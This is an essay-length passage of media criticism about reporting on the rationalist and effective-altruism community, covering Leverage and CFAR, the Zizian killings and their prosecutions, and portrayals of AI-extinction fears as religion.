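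Brennan's comparison is also useful because the groups all drew on the same community. The groups that worked well had tasks in the outside world, such as learning to program or launching a cryptocurrency. The harmful ones spent their time in very long conversations about psychology and one another's motives. One former member recalled ten-hour discussions of whether eating the last chip was a sign of selfishness. CFAR also developed psychological techniques, but it mostly tested them on outside volunteers for about an hour each, and it doesn't seem to have reached Leverage's extremes. Ten interviews can't prove that this pattern holds generally, but the pattern is more informative than a general complaint about rationalists.

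One member commenting in the thread on Curzi thought the community "kinda selects for people who are easy to abuse", since newcomers are willing to donate, work for a cause and take strange ideas seriously. They also can't tell who has standing, so a confident stranger may seem to speak for everyone. Salamon acknowledged in the same thread that she knew of nobody putting in the effort needed to protect a community of many hundreds of people.

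It is harder to say how much of the structure comes from effective altruism itself. Only about a third of the residents of the San Francisco house TIME described were effective altruists, and the house had no formal connection with the movement. One of the women in the article later put much of the blame on the Bay Area's "hacker houses", where programmers live and do business together without a personnel department. Her explanation is compatible with the article but suggests different remedies. Whether such harm is more common in this community than elsewhere is a separate question.

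The evidence of a cult is weaker and consists mostly of comparisons. Several of the women in *Time* described effective altruism as "cult-like". One, who felt she was "being sucked into a cult", was talking about a polyamorous relationship with one man. Gopalakrishnan was referring to how people defended accused men and used the language of reason to override her instincts. Both observations deserve attention, but neither describes a leader or a group that controlled its members' lives.

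Taylor used the word "cult" with reservations. In her first post she disagreed that being a "cult" was the main problem with Leverage or MIRI, because that made what happened there seem much worse than what could happen at a normal company. She thought ordinary corporations often damaged their employees too, and she did not regret choosing MIRI over Google. But one episode did seem "culty" to her and some friends. As Taylor recalled it, Salamon had complained that Vassar was lowering a MIRI colleague's opinion of Yudkowsky, which Salamon thought was bad because the community needed to agree on who its leaders were. Salamon said years later that her concern had been bias. Writers who use Taylor's breakdown to call MIRI a cult can fairly cite that episode, but they should add that she thought the specifics mattered more than the label.

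The label "cult" fits parts of Leverage best. One subgroup told an employee, Tee Barnett, that he was unintentionally passing harmful mental objects to people, and asked him to stop seeing a good friend because of it. That request is close to what scholars who still use the word "cult" mean by it. Barnett refused and left the subgroup. Leverage's staff had worried about becoming a cult, and had watched a video called "How to Start a Cult" several times to avoid it. Brennan's interviewees said that there was no single wrongdoer and that in the worst groups everyone was both victim and perpetrator, which differs from the usual picture of a leader and his followers.

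By September 2026 writers were using these accounts to judge warnings about AI. According to the subtitle of Duncan's essay, which mentions "abusive experiments", this history matters now that the community's alumni are "asking for public trust on AI". The history does matter if the public is expected to rely on these people to supervise themselves, because Leverage investigated itself and CFAR's own committee largely cleared Dill. But it isn't evidence about whether a capable AI system would resist being shut down.

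## How the Zizian killings were tied to the wider community

In 2021 Scott Alexander blamed most of the psychotic breakdowns around MIRI on two circles, one around Michael Vassar and the other around Ziz LaSota, a computer engineer and blogger. Thirteen months later, people close to LaSota were involved in the first of several violent deaths. Six people had died by the end of January 2025, and crime reporters were having to explain LessWrong to their readers. LaSota had a real connection to the community. She had come to the Bay Area to work on AI safety and had attended the community's workshops, but she had fallen out with its institutions years before anyone was killed.

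### The protest, the deaths and the arrests

LaSota moved to the Bay Area in 2016, according to the journalist Max Read, whose newsletter published one of the first long accounts of the case. She became a familiar figure at MIRI and CFAR events. CFAR's staff grew worried about her behaviour and her theory that the two halves of a brain are separate people, and stopped inviting her. By 2019 someone senior at CFAR had told her she was probably "net negative" for AI safety efforts.

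In November 2019 LaSota and three associates put on masks and blocked the entrance to a CFAR reunion at a retreat in Sonoma County. Police wrongly believed the protesters were armed, and children from another group were staying on the site, so a SWAT team went in. Officers arrested all four. They also mistook a maintenance worker with a hatchet for a fifth protester and searched for him. The protesters accused CFAR's staff of provoking the raid with a false report. They sued the county, and a court dismissed the case.

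By 2022 several of the group were living in converted box trucks on a lot in Vallejo owned by Curtis Lind, who was evicting them over unpaid rent. According to Courthouse News, a legal news service, a tenant asked Lind to look at a leak two days before the sheriff's office was due to clear the lot, and when he bent down somebody hit him on the head. He woke with a sword through his body and three tenants standing over him with knives. Lind, who was 80, drew a gun and shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian, one of the 2019 protesters.

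Six weeks later, on New Year's Eve 2022, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of LaSota's friend Michelle Zajko, were shot at their home in Pennsylvania. On 17 January 2025, an attacker stabbed Lind to death outside his property before he could testify about the events of 2022. Three days later, Border Patrol agent David Maland stopped a car in northern Vermont carrying two of LaSota's associates, Teresa Youngblut and Ophelia Bauckholt. Maland and Bauckholt died in the gunfight that followed. In February, officers in western Maryland arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank after a landowner called the police about campers.

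A year after the Vermont shooting, WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* counted seven defendants in three states. Prosecutors in a fourth, Pennsylvania, filed murder charges in June 2026. In early December 2026 the main cases stood like this:

| Defendant | Charges | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander "Somni" Leatham and Suri Dao | Attempted murder of Lind in 2022; murder of Borhanian | Trial due to start in January 2027 |
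| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind in 2025 | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial; could face the death penalty |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland, among other offences | Pleaded not guilty; prosecutors are seeking the death penalty |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of both her parents; conspiracy | Charged in June 2026; had earlier denied involvement |
| Ziz LaSota | Possessing guns and ammunition while a fugitive (federal) | Pleaded not guilty; will represent herself |
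| LaSota, Zajko and Daniel Blank | Trespassing, gun and drug offences (Maryland) | Pretrial hearings held in January 2026 |

No jury has yet heard any of the murder cases, and some may be difficult to prosecute. The charge of murdering Borhanian rests on the theory that her companions were responsible for her death because they started the fight in which Lind shot her. The Independent called the prosecution's position in that case "precarious" after its main witness died. Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025) reported that a judge then suspended the proceedings against Dao because of Dao's health. According to Washington Examiner's *‘Zizian’ suspect to represent self at trial*, Leatham was also due in court over a third attempt to escape from custody.

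In Vermont, Youngblut's lawyers are disputing how the gunfight happened. Keays (2026), in *‘Substantial concerns’*, quotes a defence filing that questions the "accuracy and forthrightness" of the officers' accounts. The judge is impatient with both sides. At the first hearing in over a year, she took over supervision of how the government shares its evidence (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

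The Pennsylvania prosecutor, Tanner Rouse, told reporters he was "very certain" that Michelle Zajko had been in the house and had arranged her parents' deaths, but he didn't claim to know who fired the gun or who else was involved (Keays, 2026, *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged*). A year earlier, Zajko had written to the media, "I didn't murder my parents."

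LaSota herself doesn't face a murder charge. The court in Maryland will decide whether she had guns while on the run. *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) oddly uses "alleged" in its headline, a word reporters normally keep for accusations a court will decide. Leading a cult isn't a crime, and no verdict in the case will settle whether she led one. She rejects both "Zizian" and "cult".

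### How reporters found the connection

National coverage of the Vermont killing first focused on immigration. Read recounts that the *New York Post* reported a "migrant suspect" and that popular Twitter accounts called the killer an illegal immigrant. But Youngblut was an American computer-science student, and Bauckholt was a German trader with a valid visa. Then Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recognised Bauckholt's name. She wrote "Oh no" on Twitter and said Bauckholt was "involved with rationalist discourse" and "somewhat of a Ziz fan".

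A week after the shooting, the non-profit newsroom Open Vallejo reported that Youngblut and Snyder had applied for a marriage licence together, which connected a killing in California with one in Vermont. Federal prosecutors connected both to Pennsylvania, because they believed Michelle Zajko had bought the guns found in Vermont. Within about ten days, reporters had used public records to establish these solid links between the suspects.

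Journalists linked the killings to the rationalist community mostly through material the community had compiled itself. An anonymous rationalist coined the name "Zizians" on a website put up after the 2019 protest to warn people about LaSota. The people it describes don't use the name, and don't consider themselves members of a group with a leader. Read says he pieced together his account from "copious but often impenetrable" material assembled by rationalists and fellow travellers. The warnings are good evidence that the community had rejected LaSota, but they also made it much easier for an outsider to portray her as a product of it.

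### What each outlet called them and what it blamed

Open Vallejo, the *San Francisco Chronicle* and SFGate did much of the early reporting. Read's newsletter and the podcast TrueAnon tackled the subject within two weeks of the Vermont shooting, and TrueAnon dealt with the Zizians and the rationalists in a single episode. *Wired* published a long investigation by Evan Ratliff in February, and *Vox* an explainer a few days later. The *Guardian* and the podcast Behind the Bastards followed in March. The *New York Times* ran its big feature, by Christopher Beam, in July. Their headlines and main lines of explanation differ a good deal:

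| Outlet | How it placed the group | What it put first |
|---|---|---|
| Open Vallejo | A "fringe" Bay Area group | Links between the suspects, then "extreme ideology" |
| *San Francisco Chronicle* | A "mysterious group with roots in the Bay Area" | The leader and her isolated recruits; later, psychiatric crises |
| SFGate | A "death cult" and "fringe group" | The danger to the public |
| Read | A "Rationalist cult" | Ideas, and the kind of person they attract |
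| *Wired* | A breakaway group in open conflict with MIRI and CFAR | A chain of grievances and escalating clashes |
| *Vox* | "Post-rationalist" | The leader, with "cult" in quotation marks |
| *Guardian* | People who had wanted to save the world from AI | Fear of AI |
| Behind the Bastards | A "death cult" | Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel |
| *New York Times*, July | An offshoot of the rationalists | LaSota, and her fear of AI |

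The local crime reporters were the most careful. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) attributes its account of Lind's killing to the prosecutors' complaint, including the claim that Snyder was "lying in wait" and wanted to stop Lind testifying. Two months later, Hopkins wrote for the same newsroom that Snyder and the defendants in the 2022 case "appear to hold ties" to the group. Local reporters had reason to be careful, since they would be covering the case in court for the next two years.

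"Rationalist cult" is the most misleading label in the table. It correctly identifies where the group came from but omits that the community had expelled LaSota, though Read explains the quarrel later in the article. "Post-rationalist" is confusing because the word already referred to a separate, harmless set of former rationalists interested in things like meditation. The *Wall Street Journal* included both the group's origin and the expulsion in its headline, which said investigators now linked a series of killings to people expelled from a Silicon Valley "intellectual society". Courthouse News called them an "anti-AI group", but LaSota wanted to work on making AI safe, and one of her complaints about MIRI was that its plans for a friendly AI ignored animals.

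The Nation (2025) was fair on the main point, reporting that LaSota encouraged her followers to confront the rationalist community and that rationalists don't generally share her beliefs. But its next sentence mentioned that MIRI and CFAR had received money from Peter Thiel, who is "known for his aversion to democracy", though his politics have no apparent connection to the stabbing of a landlord.

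Ratliff's reporting is unusually patient. Longreads' *The Delirious Violent Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025) credits him with years of work on the story and quotes him on feeling "trapped in its world, subject to its terms". He wrote of "the group that some called the Zizians", which avoids endorsing the name. The print version, *Two Violent Years on the Trail of the Zizians* (Ratliff, 2025), opens by revealing that most of the people involved end up dead, maimed, in jail or in hiding. He calls the story "a tragedy from almost any angle". Because his account moves from one event to the next, it shows how the raid in Sonoma County, the debts and the eviction each made things worse, details that a story starting from doctrine tends to leave out.

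### Gender as the explanation

Most of the group are transgender or non-binary, and some outlets based their explanation of the killings on that. Blaze Media's *Andy Ngo exposes the Zizians* (2026) promotes a book subtitled "Inside a Trans Death Cult" and lists the group's convictions as "militant veganism, apocalyptic AI beliefs, and extremist gender ideology". The Washington Examiner's *Proceedings paused against ‘Zizian’ murder suspect following competency claims* calls Leatham a "transgender co-defendant" and Lind "a grandfather of four". The full headline of the Associated Press's *‘Zizian’ cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026) also lists AI.

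Gender mattered inside the group. LaSota taught that each half of a person's brain could have its own gender, and wrote that transgender women were uniquely suited to AI safety research. A CFAR employee told the *Chronicle* that LaSota sought out trans women who were "extremely vulnerable and isolated". One of Read's readers made a similar point more sympathetically, suggesting that people who lose their families' support during a transition are easier to recruit with offers of friends and housing. That argument is about isolation, and is no reason to think that being transgender makes anyone violent. Seven defendants are also too few to support a judgement about trans people.

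Rationalists can fairly ask for the same treatment, since seven defendants are no basis for judging them either. The parallel isn't perfect, though, because "rationalist" describes a set of ideas and institutions. LaSota learned some of her ideas from the community's writing and met people at its events, so it makes sense to ask what the writing and events contributed.

### Four murders, six deaths or eight

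The death toll is an easy way to check the accuracy of the coverage, since nobody disputes who died. The six dead are Borhanian, the two Zajkos, Lind, Maland and Bauckholt.

Federal prosecutors have connected the group to the murders of four people, Lind, Maland and the Zajkos, none of whom belonged to it. Two others who died, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were members or at least close to the group. Lind shot Borhanian in self-defense, and Bauckholt died in the exchange of fire with the Border Patrol. "Six deaths" is therefore correct, and most of the press used that or something equivalent. SFist's *Accused murder suspect and Zizian cult member accuses jailers of detransitioning her* (2025) has the most helpful version, "the deaths of six people to date in four separate incidents". Keays writes of "six homicides", which is also correct, because a homicide is any killing of one person by another,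 lawful or not.

Read opens by saying the group has been "implicated in at least six murders since 2022". His own timeline doesn't support this, because it describes Lind shooting Borhanian. The count is five at most, and that includes Borhanian because California prosecutors charged Leatham and Dao with murdering her. A count of six would have to include Bauckholt, and Read presumably didn't mean that the Border Patrol murdered her. SFist's reference to "the murder of fellow Zizian Emma Borhanian" matches the California charge, but without an explanation it sounds as though the group killed one of its own members.

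Some outlets counted more than six deaths. Blaze Media's headline gave "8 violent deaths" without a breakdown. Read mentions two associates of LaSota who died by suicide, Maia Pasek in 2018 and Jay Winterford in 2021, and adding them to the six would make eight. Adding only one would explain the figure of seven that some other outlets gave. If the totals were reached this way, they combine a suicide, a shooting in self-defence and the stabbing of a witness.

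Other errors follow the same pattern, and the worst are in fast or second-hand accounts. Read calls Lind "Carl" throughout and puts Youngblut in a "Honda Prius". More seriously, he states as fact that Leatham drove the sword through Lind, although Lind said he was unconscious at the time. He also places Gwen Danielson, another of the 2019 protesters, at the scene. Danielson, who faces no charges over any of the deaths, told *Rolling Stone* in April 2026 of breaking off contact with the group before the attack. Specialist reporters can be careless too. Courthouse News wrote that "another Zizian, Maximilian Snyder" killed Lind, and in the same sentence that Snyder was awaiting trial. A related Courthouse News story said that LaSota had not been charged over "any of the killings her followers have carried out", which presents the guilt of several people as fact.

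### The case for a real connection

LaSota moved to California to join the rationalist community, and Bauckholt became interested in it after a CFAR event in 2019. After his arrest, Snyder dictated a letter addressed to Yudkowsky, describing himself as a former follower. LaSota also talked with Vassar about "jailbreaking" people from conventional society, a term Alexander noticed on LaSota's blog.

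Anna Salamon, CFAR's co-founder, had earlier objected to admitting LaSota to a fellowship because of LaSota's strange beliefs and her behaviour at previous events, but a committee overruled Salamon. LaSota and some friends had been experimenting with putting one half of the brain to sleep at a time, and Pasek reportedly died by suicide during these experiments. According to the *Chronicle*, LaSota later cited the death to Salamon as proof that the technique worked.

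Some of the Zizians' ideas also came from the community. Timeless decision theory, which Roko used for his basilisk, favours refusing blackmail on principle. According to the warning website, LaSota's circle stretched this into a rule that surrender is never valid, because fighting bitterly deters anyone from coercing you. A person who believed that might see attacking a landlord as a matter of principle.

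This is the most specific link anyone has proposed between rationalist theory and the violence, but it is weaker than it looks. Read looked for the rule in LaSota's writing and couldn't find it, though he thought it sounded like her. The rule also misapplies the theory. Refusing to yield helps only against people who make threats because they expect them to work. Lind wanted his rent or his land, and he had good reason to call the sheriff however he expected his tenants to respond.

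Salamon conceded more broadly to the *New York Times* that the belief that AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody is already part of the way to "doomsday cult dynamics". Her remark is significant because she ran CFAR and had strong reason to deny it. If the fate of everyone on Earth depends on what a few people do in the next few years, ordinary obligations like paying rent can seem trivial.

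Read's own theory is about temperament. He quotes LessWrong's description of the people it suits, who want to improve themselves and are "not afraid to reach weird conclusions if the arguments seem valid". He thinks this describes someone who feels inadequate, longs for company and can't dismiss an argument just because it sounds crazy. The theory has some merit, and it fits what members said about newcomers in the discussion of Leverage. But LessWrong's description also includes changing your mind in response to evidence, a habit that should help people leave. Thousands of people with this temperament read LaSota's blog posts, or could have, and didn't join the group. Brennan's interviews about several harmful groups are also better evidence on this point than one extreme case.

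### The case for treating them as enemies of the community

Nearly all of LaSota's ties to the community date from before the end of 2019. After the protest, she and the community were hostile to each other. She accused MIRI of covering up sexual abuse, based on a former employee's unproven allegation, and accused CFAR of discriminating against trans women. Rationalists published warnings. The website appeared soon after the protest, and Alexander described her circle on LessWrong in October 2021. In early 2023, a writer using the name SefaShapiro published a detailed alert, which LessWrong users linked to and discussed. All of this happened before the two killings that made the group famous.

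It is hard to see what more the community could have done by then, since arresting people was up to the police. According to SefaShapiro, officers met LaSota at the scene of the 2022 attack and knew there was a warrant out for her, but let her go because she said she needed a hospital. Pennsylvania police arrested her in January 2023 in a hotel room they were searching for the weapon that killed the Zajkos. She got out on bail and stopped coming to court.

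A more common but weaker defence is that seven defendants are a tiny fraction of a community of thousands. It is weaker because murder is rare everywhere, and a population of a few thousand would normally see much less than one a year. A better argument is that the deaths all trace back to one small group of friends, so they reveal a lot about that group but little about everyone else.

The known motives don't fit the most popular headlines either. The *Guardian* headline began "They wanted to save us from a dark AI future" and then mentioned the six deaths. Four months later the *New York Times* used "She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started". Both headlines have the order of events right, but they suggest that wanting to save the world from AI led to the killings. The victims were a landlord, a retirement-age couple and a border guard. Prosecutors have set out a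 motive in detail only for the killing of Lind, which was to get rid of a witness, and nobody has shown that any of the six died for a reason to do with AI.

The protesters' 2019 leaflet also complicates the idea that they had simply taken rationalist fears too far. In Read's transcription, it says "Two futures only? Extinction vs Utopia," and then "Why two?" The protesters also asked in it what would stop a powerful AI from serving an unjust master. So LaSota's group was attacking the all-or-nothing picture of the future that Salamon described six years later as partway to a doomsday cult. They may have absorbed the urgency while rejecting that picture, but they were certainly not doing what MIRI had taught them.

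The *New York Times* and the *Boston Globe* both compared the group to the Manson Family. The comparison implies that a leader sent others to kill, which may turn out to be right. But Manson was convicted of murder, and prosecutors haven't charged LaSota with murder in the nearly two years since her arrest. The Zajko case could change this, because Rouse says he is looking for accomplices he can't yet name.

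Yudkowsky told the *Times* that the story was sad, and explained it by the kind of people the community had attracted. He said the early rationalists had thought it important to tolerate weird people, many of whom felt they had found a home. Some of them, he said, turned out to be genuinely crazy, in a way that spread to others who were susceptible. This is plausible, and Salamon's attempt to exclude LaSota shows how the tolerance worked in practice. It is also a more comfortable explanation than Salamon's, because it doesn't blame the community's ideas. Her remark suggests that those ideas were partly responsible for what happened to people who were already fragile. The evidence about LaSota's recruits fits both explanations.

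Snyder dictated a 1,500-word letter addressed to Yudkowsky over a jail telephone. Yudkowsky never read it, telling the *Chronicle* that "audience should not be a reward for crime."

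## How fear of AI came to be reported as an apocalyptic religion

The stories about Leverage and the Zizians were about things people had done, but from 2023 more of the coverage was about the belief that AI may kill everyone. Writers compared this forecast to a prophecy and the people making it to religious believers, often without explaining why anyone would expect such a thing. The cult label could now be applied to far more people, because it covered anyone who shared the belief, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and not just those who had lived in the group houses.

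Writers were already using the language of apocalyptic religion to mock technologists' hopes a few years before they used it mostly about fear of AI. Mind Matters' *Silicon Valley's Strange, Apocalyptic Cult* (2019) was about technologists who hoped to beat death, as were earlier jokes about Ray Kurzweil's promises. It quoted the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff on a "prophetic belief system" in the business plans of Google, Uber, Facebook and Amazon.

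### What the comparison can tell a reader

Some of the resemblance to religion is deliberate. Duncan recounts how Raymond Arnold, a web developer raised between Catholicism and atheism, invited nineteen friends to a New York apartment in 2011 to try out a holiday he had designed. They sang about the first winter campfires, put out the last candle and sat together in the dark. In December 2025 the holiday, called Secular Solstice, drew nearly five hundred people to a Berkeley music hall, with a choir of twenty-eight. At the darkest point Arnold told them, "Guys… I don’t think we’re gonna make it." He helps run LessWrong and Lighthaven, and has described his role as "village priest".

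A reporter who calls this religious is describing it accurately, and could also ask whether it is harder to change your mind about something you have sung about with your friends, and what happens to members who decide the danger is small. Arnold himself put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 50% and doubted that his ceremony could still deal with extinction in a psychologically healthy way, so the evening ended with an "aftercare" gathering around a firepit.

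None of this shows whether the forecast is right. If astronomers announced that an asteroid had a one in ten chance of hitting the Earth, some people would hold vigils, quit their jobs and quarrel with their families, whether or not it eventually hit. Still, people who get their friends, work and sense of purpose from a belief are poor judges of it, so a reader who learns about the choir might reasonably put less weight on the singers' confidence. That is a reason to examine the argument or ask people outside the community, but many of the stories did neither.

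Not every comparison with religion has been hostile. Plough's *Simulating Religion* (2018), a Christian's assessment of the community, argued that Christians who dismissed tech culture were missing something. Members have also seriously considered whether rationalism is a religion. The LessWrong post *Is Rationalism a Religion* defines cults as "just religious sects that are new, horrible, or both", and applies a formula for wanting to believe whatever is true, which it jokingly calls one of the community's "most ancient texts".

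In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, published in the British magazine *Prospect* in September 2026, Mudd uses the idea of apocalypse without mocking anyone. She draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima that people can build things whose effects they cannot imagine. People can picture nuclear war as a mushroom cloud, but "loss of control" over an AI is abstract, so someone can accept that it might happen and feel little. She also applies the idea of apocalypse to the people racing to build AI, some of whom see catastrophe as a possible passage to something greater. Her article helps explain why the public argument is so strange, and leaves readers free to judge the risk.

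### After FTX

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, reporters had good reason to ask what Sam Bankman-Fried's money had paid for. Nitasha Tiku, who had written the *Observer*'s party story ten years before, was by then at the *Washington Post*. In July 2023 she reported on a billionaire-backed movement recruiting students to work on the dangers of AI. The headline described elite universities like Stanford as "fixated on the AI apocalypse".

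Yudkowsky himself gave critics stronger material. In March 2023 *Time* published his essay calling for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. He wrote that preventing extinction should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to that end. Gyges reproduces the passage and summarises it as risking nuclear war "to prevent AI research from happening anywhere on Earth". The proposal is startling, but that summary is too broad, because the passage is about large training runs, which plenty of AI research doesn't need.

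Someone who thinks a training run could kill everyone might well consider some risk of nuclear war the lesser danger. A reader who never hears that premise sees Yudkowsky only as a man who wants to bomb computers. Critics can fairly answer that a belief that could justify almost anything deserves extra suspicion, and that Yudkowsky should have to defend it in detail. But a writer has to tell readers what the premise is before pressing him on it.

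*Politico*'s reporting that October made its case without religious language. Brendan Bordelon found that Open Philanthropy, the funder linked to effective altruism, was paying through a nonprofit for AI fellows who worked in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told him that this steered lawmakers towards speculative dangers and away from harms AI was already causing. The people involved can confirm or dispute these claims, because they concern who pays whom and to what effect. The possible conflict of interest does not depend on whether the fellows believe AI could cause human extinction.

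### The *Times* article of August 2025

Metz covered the community and the belief together in an article headlined "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". He used property records and a legal complaint to establish that the owners of Lighthaven had bought it for $16.5 million, with funds from the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn and from Bankman-Fried, whose share they later returned. He also made a good case that the community mattered, naming Shane Legg of DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the safety researcher Paul Christiano among the people it had influenced.

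Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, had refused the newspaper a tour, so some of the most atmospheric details, such as the stone cherubs and the locked door marked "Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Office", come from Sonia Joseph, the AI researcher who had spoken to *Time* and Bloomberg about misconduct and had since spent a summer there. "All of this feels mythic," she told Metz. Metz described the weekly reading of the Sequences as "almost like a Bible study". Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, defined religion as "text and story and ritual", which would also cover secular events such as a Burns supper.

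Of the six people Metz quotes by name, only Ozy Brennan describes AI as a danger. The quotation, from a speech at a Solstice, lists AI with nuclear war and engineered pandemics but doesn't explain the threat. Metz calls the fear "near-religious" and says that the tech industry must reckon with it "whether they are right or wrong", but never explains why anyone holds it. He introduces Roko's basilisk as "a Rationalist belief", although few respondents to the community's census accepted it.

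Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain, gave the harshest judgement, and SFist repeated both of his quotations within days. His first test for a cult was the billions at stake and the lives transformed "because of the eccentric vision of this group". That test measures influence, so it would also make a cult of any company that changes the world on a founder's hunch. He also said that cultish religions get people to ignore present problems and focus on "some fantastical future". This is closer to a real criticism, but it assumes that the future is fantastical, which is the point in dispute.

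Epstein doesn't regard religion itself as an insult. In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he explains that he trained as secular humanist clergy and fondly recalls a mentor who denied that there was a God but "never said there wouldn’t be one in the future". The word "cult" is different, and a newspaper that prints it should ask what he means by it.

### "An argument based on faith"

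Eight days after the article appeared, ZMD interviewed Metz about it on the record. ZMD said the sentence would still be perfectly informative without "near-religious". Metz replied that lay readers needed to know it was unclear how today's technology would come to destroy humanity, and added, "that’s a leap of faith, right?" When ZMD asked soon afterwards whether Metz saw the difference between an uncertain argument and a leap of faith, Metz said, "I didn’t say that."

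Metz was blunter in the audio commentary that accompanied the article. He said there was "no hard evidence" that AI would soon match the human brain, and that "It's an argument based on faith." ZMD replied that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz answered that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down, that trends sometimes stop, and that these trends were "logarithmic, they're not exponential".

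His first two points were fair in August 2025. The third was wrong, because anything that doubles at a fixed interval grows exponentially. ZMD nevertheless accepted it as "an important point". METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time had shortened to about 3.6 months. "Faith" is a poor word for an extrapolation from measurements, even though the extrapolation may be wrong.

During the interview Metz said several times, "We don't know how to get there." ZMD agreed. When Metz added that trends can slow down or stop, ZMD told him that saying so in the article would have been great. Either point would have been short, accurate and easy for a lay reader to follow. ZMD also asked how the religion theory could account for Geoffrey Hinton, whose fears evidently didn't come from a Harry Potter novel. Metz, who had broken the story of Hinton's departure from Google, replied that many of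 Hinton's students disagreed with him. That is a good reason to report a dispute among experts, but it doesn't explain why only one side should be called religious.

Readers of the interview on LessWrong mostly took ZMD's side, some of them abusively. One commenter defended Metz better than he had defended himself, writing that many *Times* readers are religious and might take "near-religious" to mean that a concern is morally demanding or has to do with the end of the world. That reading fits the adjective but not the audio commentary, in which "faith" came right after a complaint about missing evidence.

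Metz's most substantial point was that people in the community "use stronger language" themselves. The industry does too, and later that month AP's *How Silicon Valley is using religious language to talk about AI* (2025) collected remarks by some of its leading figures. Metz returned to the theme in May 2026 with an article, excerpted in New Savanna's *Building a machine God* (2026), about how people at AI companies had received a warning from Pope Leo. Jeremy Nixon, who co-founded a San Francisco house for AI developers, told Metz about scientists who had grown up on Richard Dawkins and shunned traditional religion in favour of technology.

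Accounts differ on how literally people mean such talk. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026) reports that "building God" is a running joke at Bay Area parties and that nobody she has met means it literally. Balwit is Dario Amodei's chief of staff, so she has an interest in saying so. Six months later Rayan Krishnan, who runs a firm that tests AI models, told the *New Yorker* that people spoke without irony of building a machine god. The two may know different people. Either way, the phrase describes what some people hope to build, so it is weak evidence about the people who want them to stop.

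### The book and its reviewers

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. The book lays out their argument in full, so its reviewers had less excuse than feature writers for leaving it out.

Stephen Marche nonetheless compared the book to a Scientology manual in the *New York Times*. Much of his complaint was about the parables and the tone, and that part does not identify an error in the argument. Adam Becker, reviewing the book for *The Atlantic*, called doomsayers the AI industry's useful idiots in his headline, but he also disputed the forecast, arguing that the book had not shown that superintelligence was coming. David Shariatmadari wrote in *The Guardian* that the book was clear but its conclusions were hard to accept. Becker and Shariatmadari reached very different verdicts, but both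 made claims that readers can check against the book.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic after about four months. He had spent roughly three years in AI research there and at OpenAI. On X, he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the post had passed 150 million views.

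Anthropic's staff did not disown him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. This could be because the people who know most are the most worried, or because the company promotes people who share its outlook.

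The first reports treated Coxon's warning as news. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, interviewed Coxon for Axios and established that he had left two months before his equity would have vested, which makes it hard to argue that he was trying to raise the company's value. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told her. Constantin contrasted the scientists who backed Coxon with a Pentagon official who dismissed the warning as a "doom loop". The business site The Information used more colourful language in *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* and *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*, but it asked about Wall Street, Washington and the coming share offering.

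Within a week the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name, and newsrooms had to explain the movement to their readers. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the president called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported in Semafor that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy. Scribner neutrally described the movement's ideas and money in Axios. Forlini, in *Fortune*, judged that the attacks were meant to discredit wider public worry about AI before it led to legislation, though the article itself uses the words "dogmas", "adherents" and "fervent belief".

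### From the warning to the people behind it

The writing that followed was mostly opinion about where Coxon and his supporters came from. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argued that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had belonged to an organised network before he ever joined an AI company. If so, readers were entitled to know it, because the popular version of the story described a programmer who took a fresh look at his work and became alarmed. Goertzel grants that the fear "seems heartfelt". He also has a stake in the matter, as a former research director of the Singularity Institute who has spent decades trying to build AGI. If Coxon already held his belief when he was hired, Anthropic can't have taught it to him in his four months there, which weakens the case for calling the company a cult.

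Duncan, a software engineer, published his essay on his own website a day later. Its chapter titles include "The prophet", "The gospel according to Harry Potter" and "Yudkowsky’s Apostles", but his argument is stronger than they suggest. He argues that the people who warn about AI, build it and evaluate it share friends, funders and lovers, and that the public needs to know this before trusting them. In a passage that survives in the Chinese edition, he also observes that a community devoted to overcoming irrationality can come to treat membership as proof of having overcome it. This is a real hazard, and the comparison with religion helps explain it.

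That edition, Huxiu's *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), appeared on a Chinese business and technology site only two days after the original, with a summary added at the top. Several things changed on the way:

- Coxon's warning about "the end of the decade" became one about the end of the century.
- Duncan wrote that former participants describe some psychological workshops as coercive. In the summary, CFAR stands accused of mind control.
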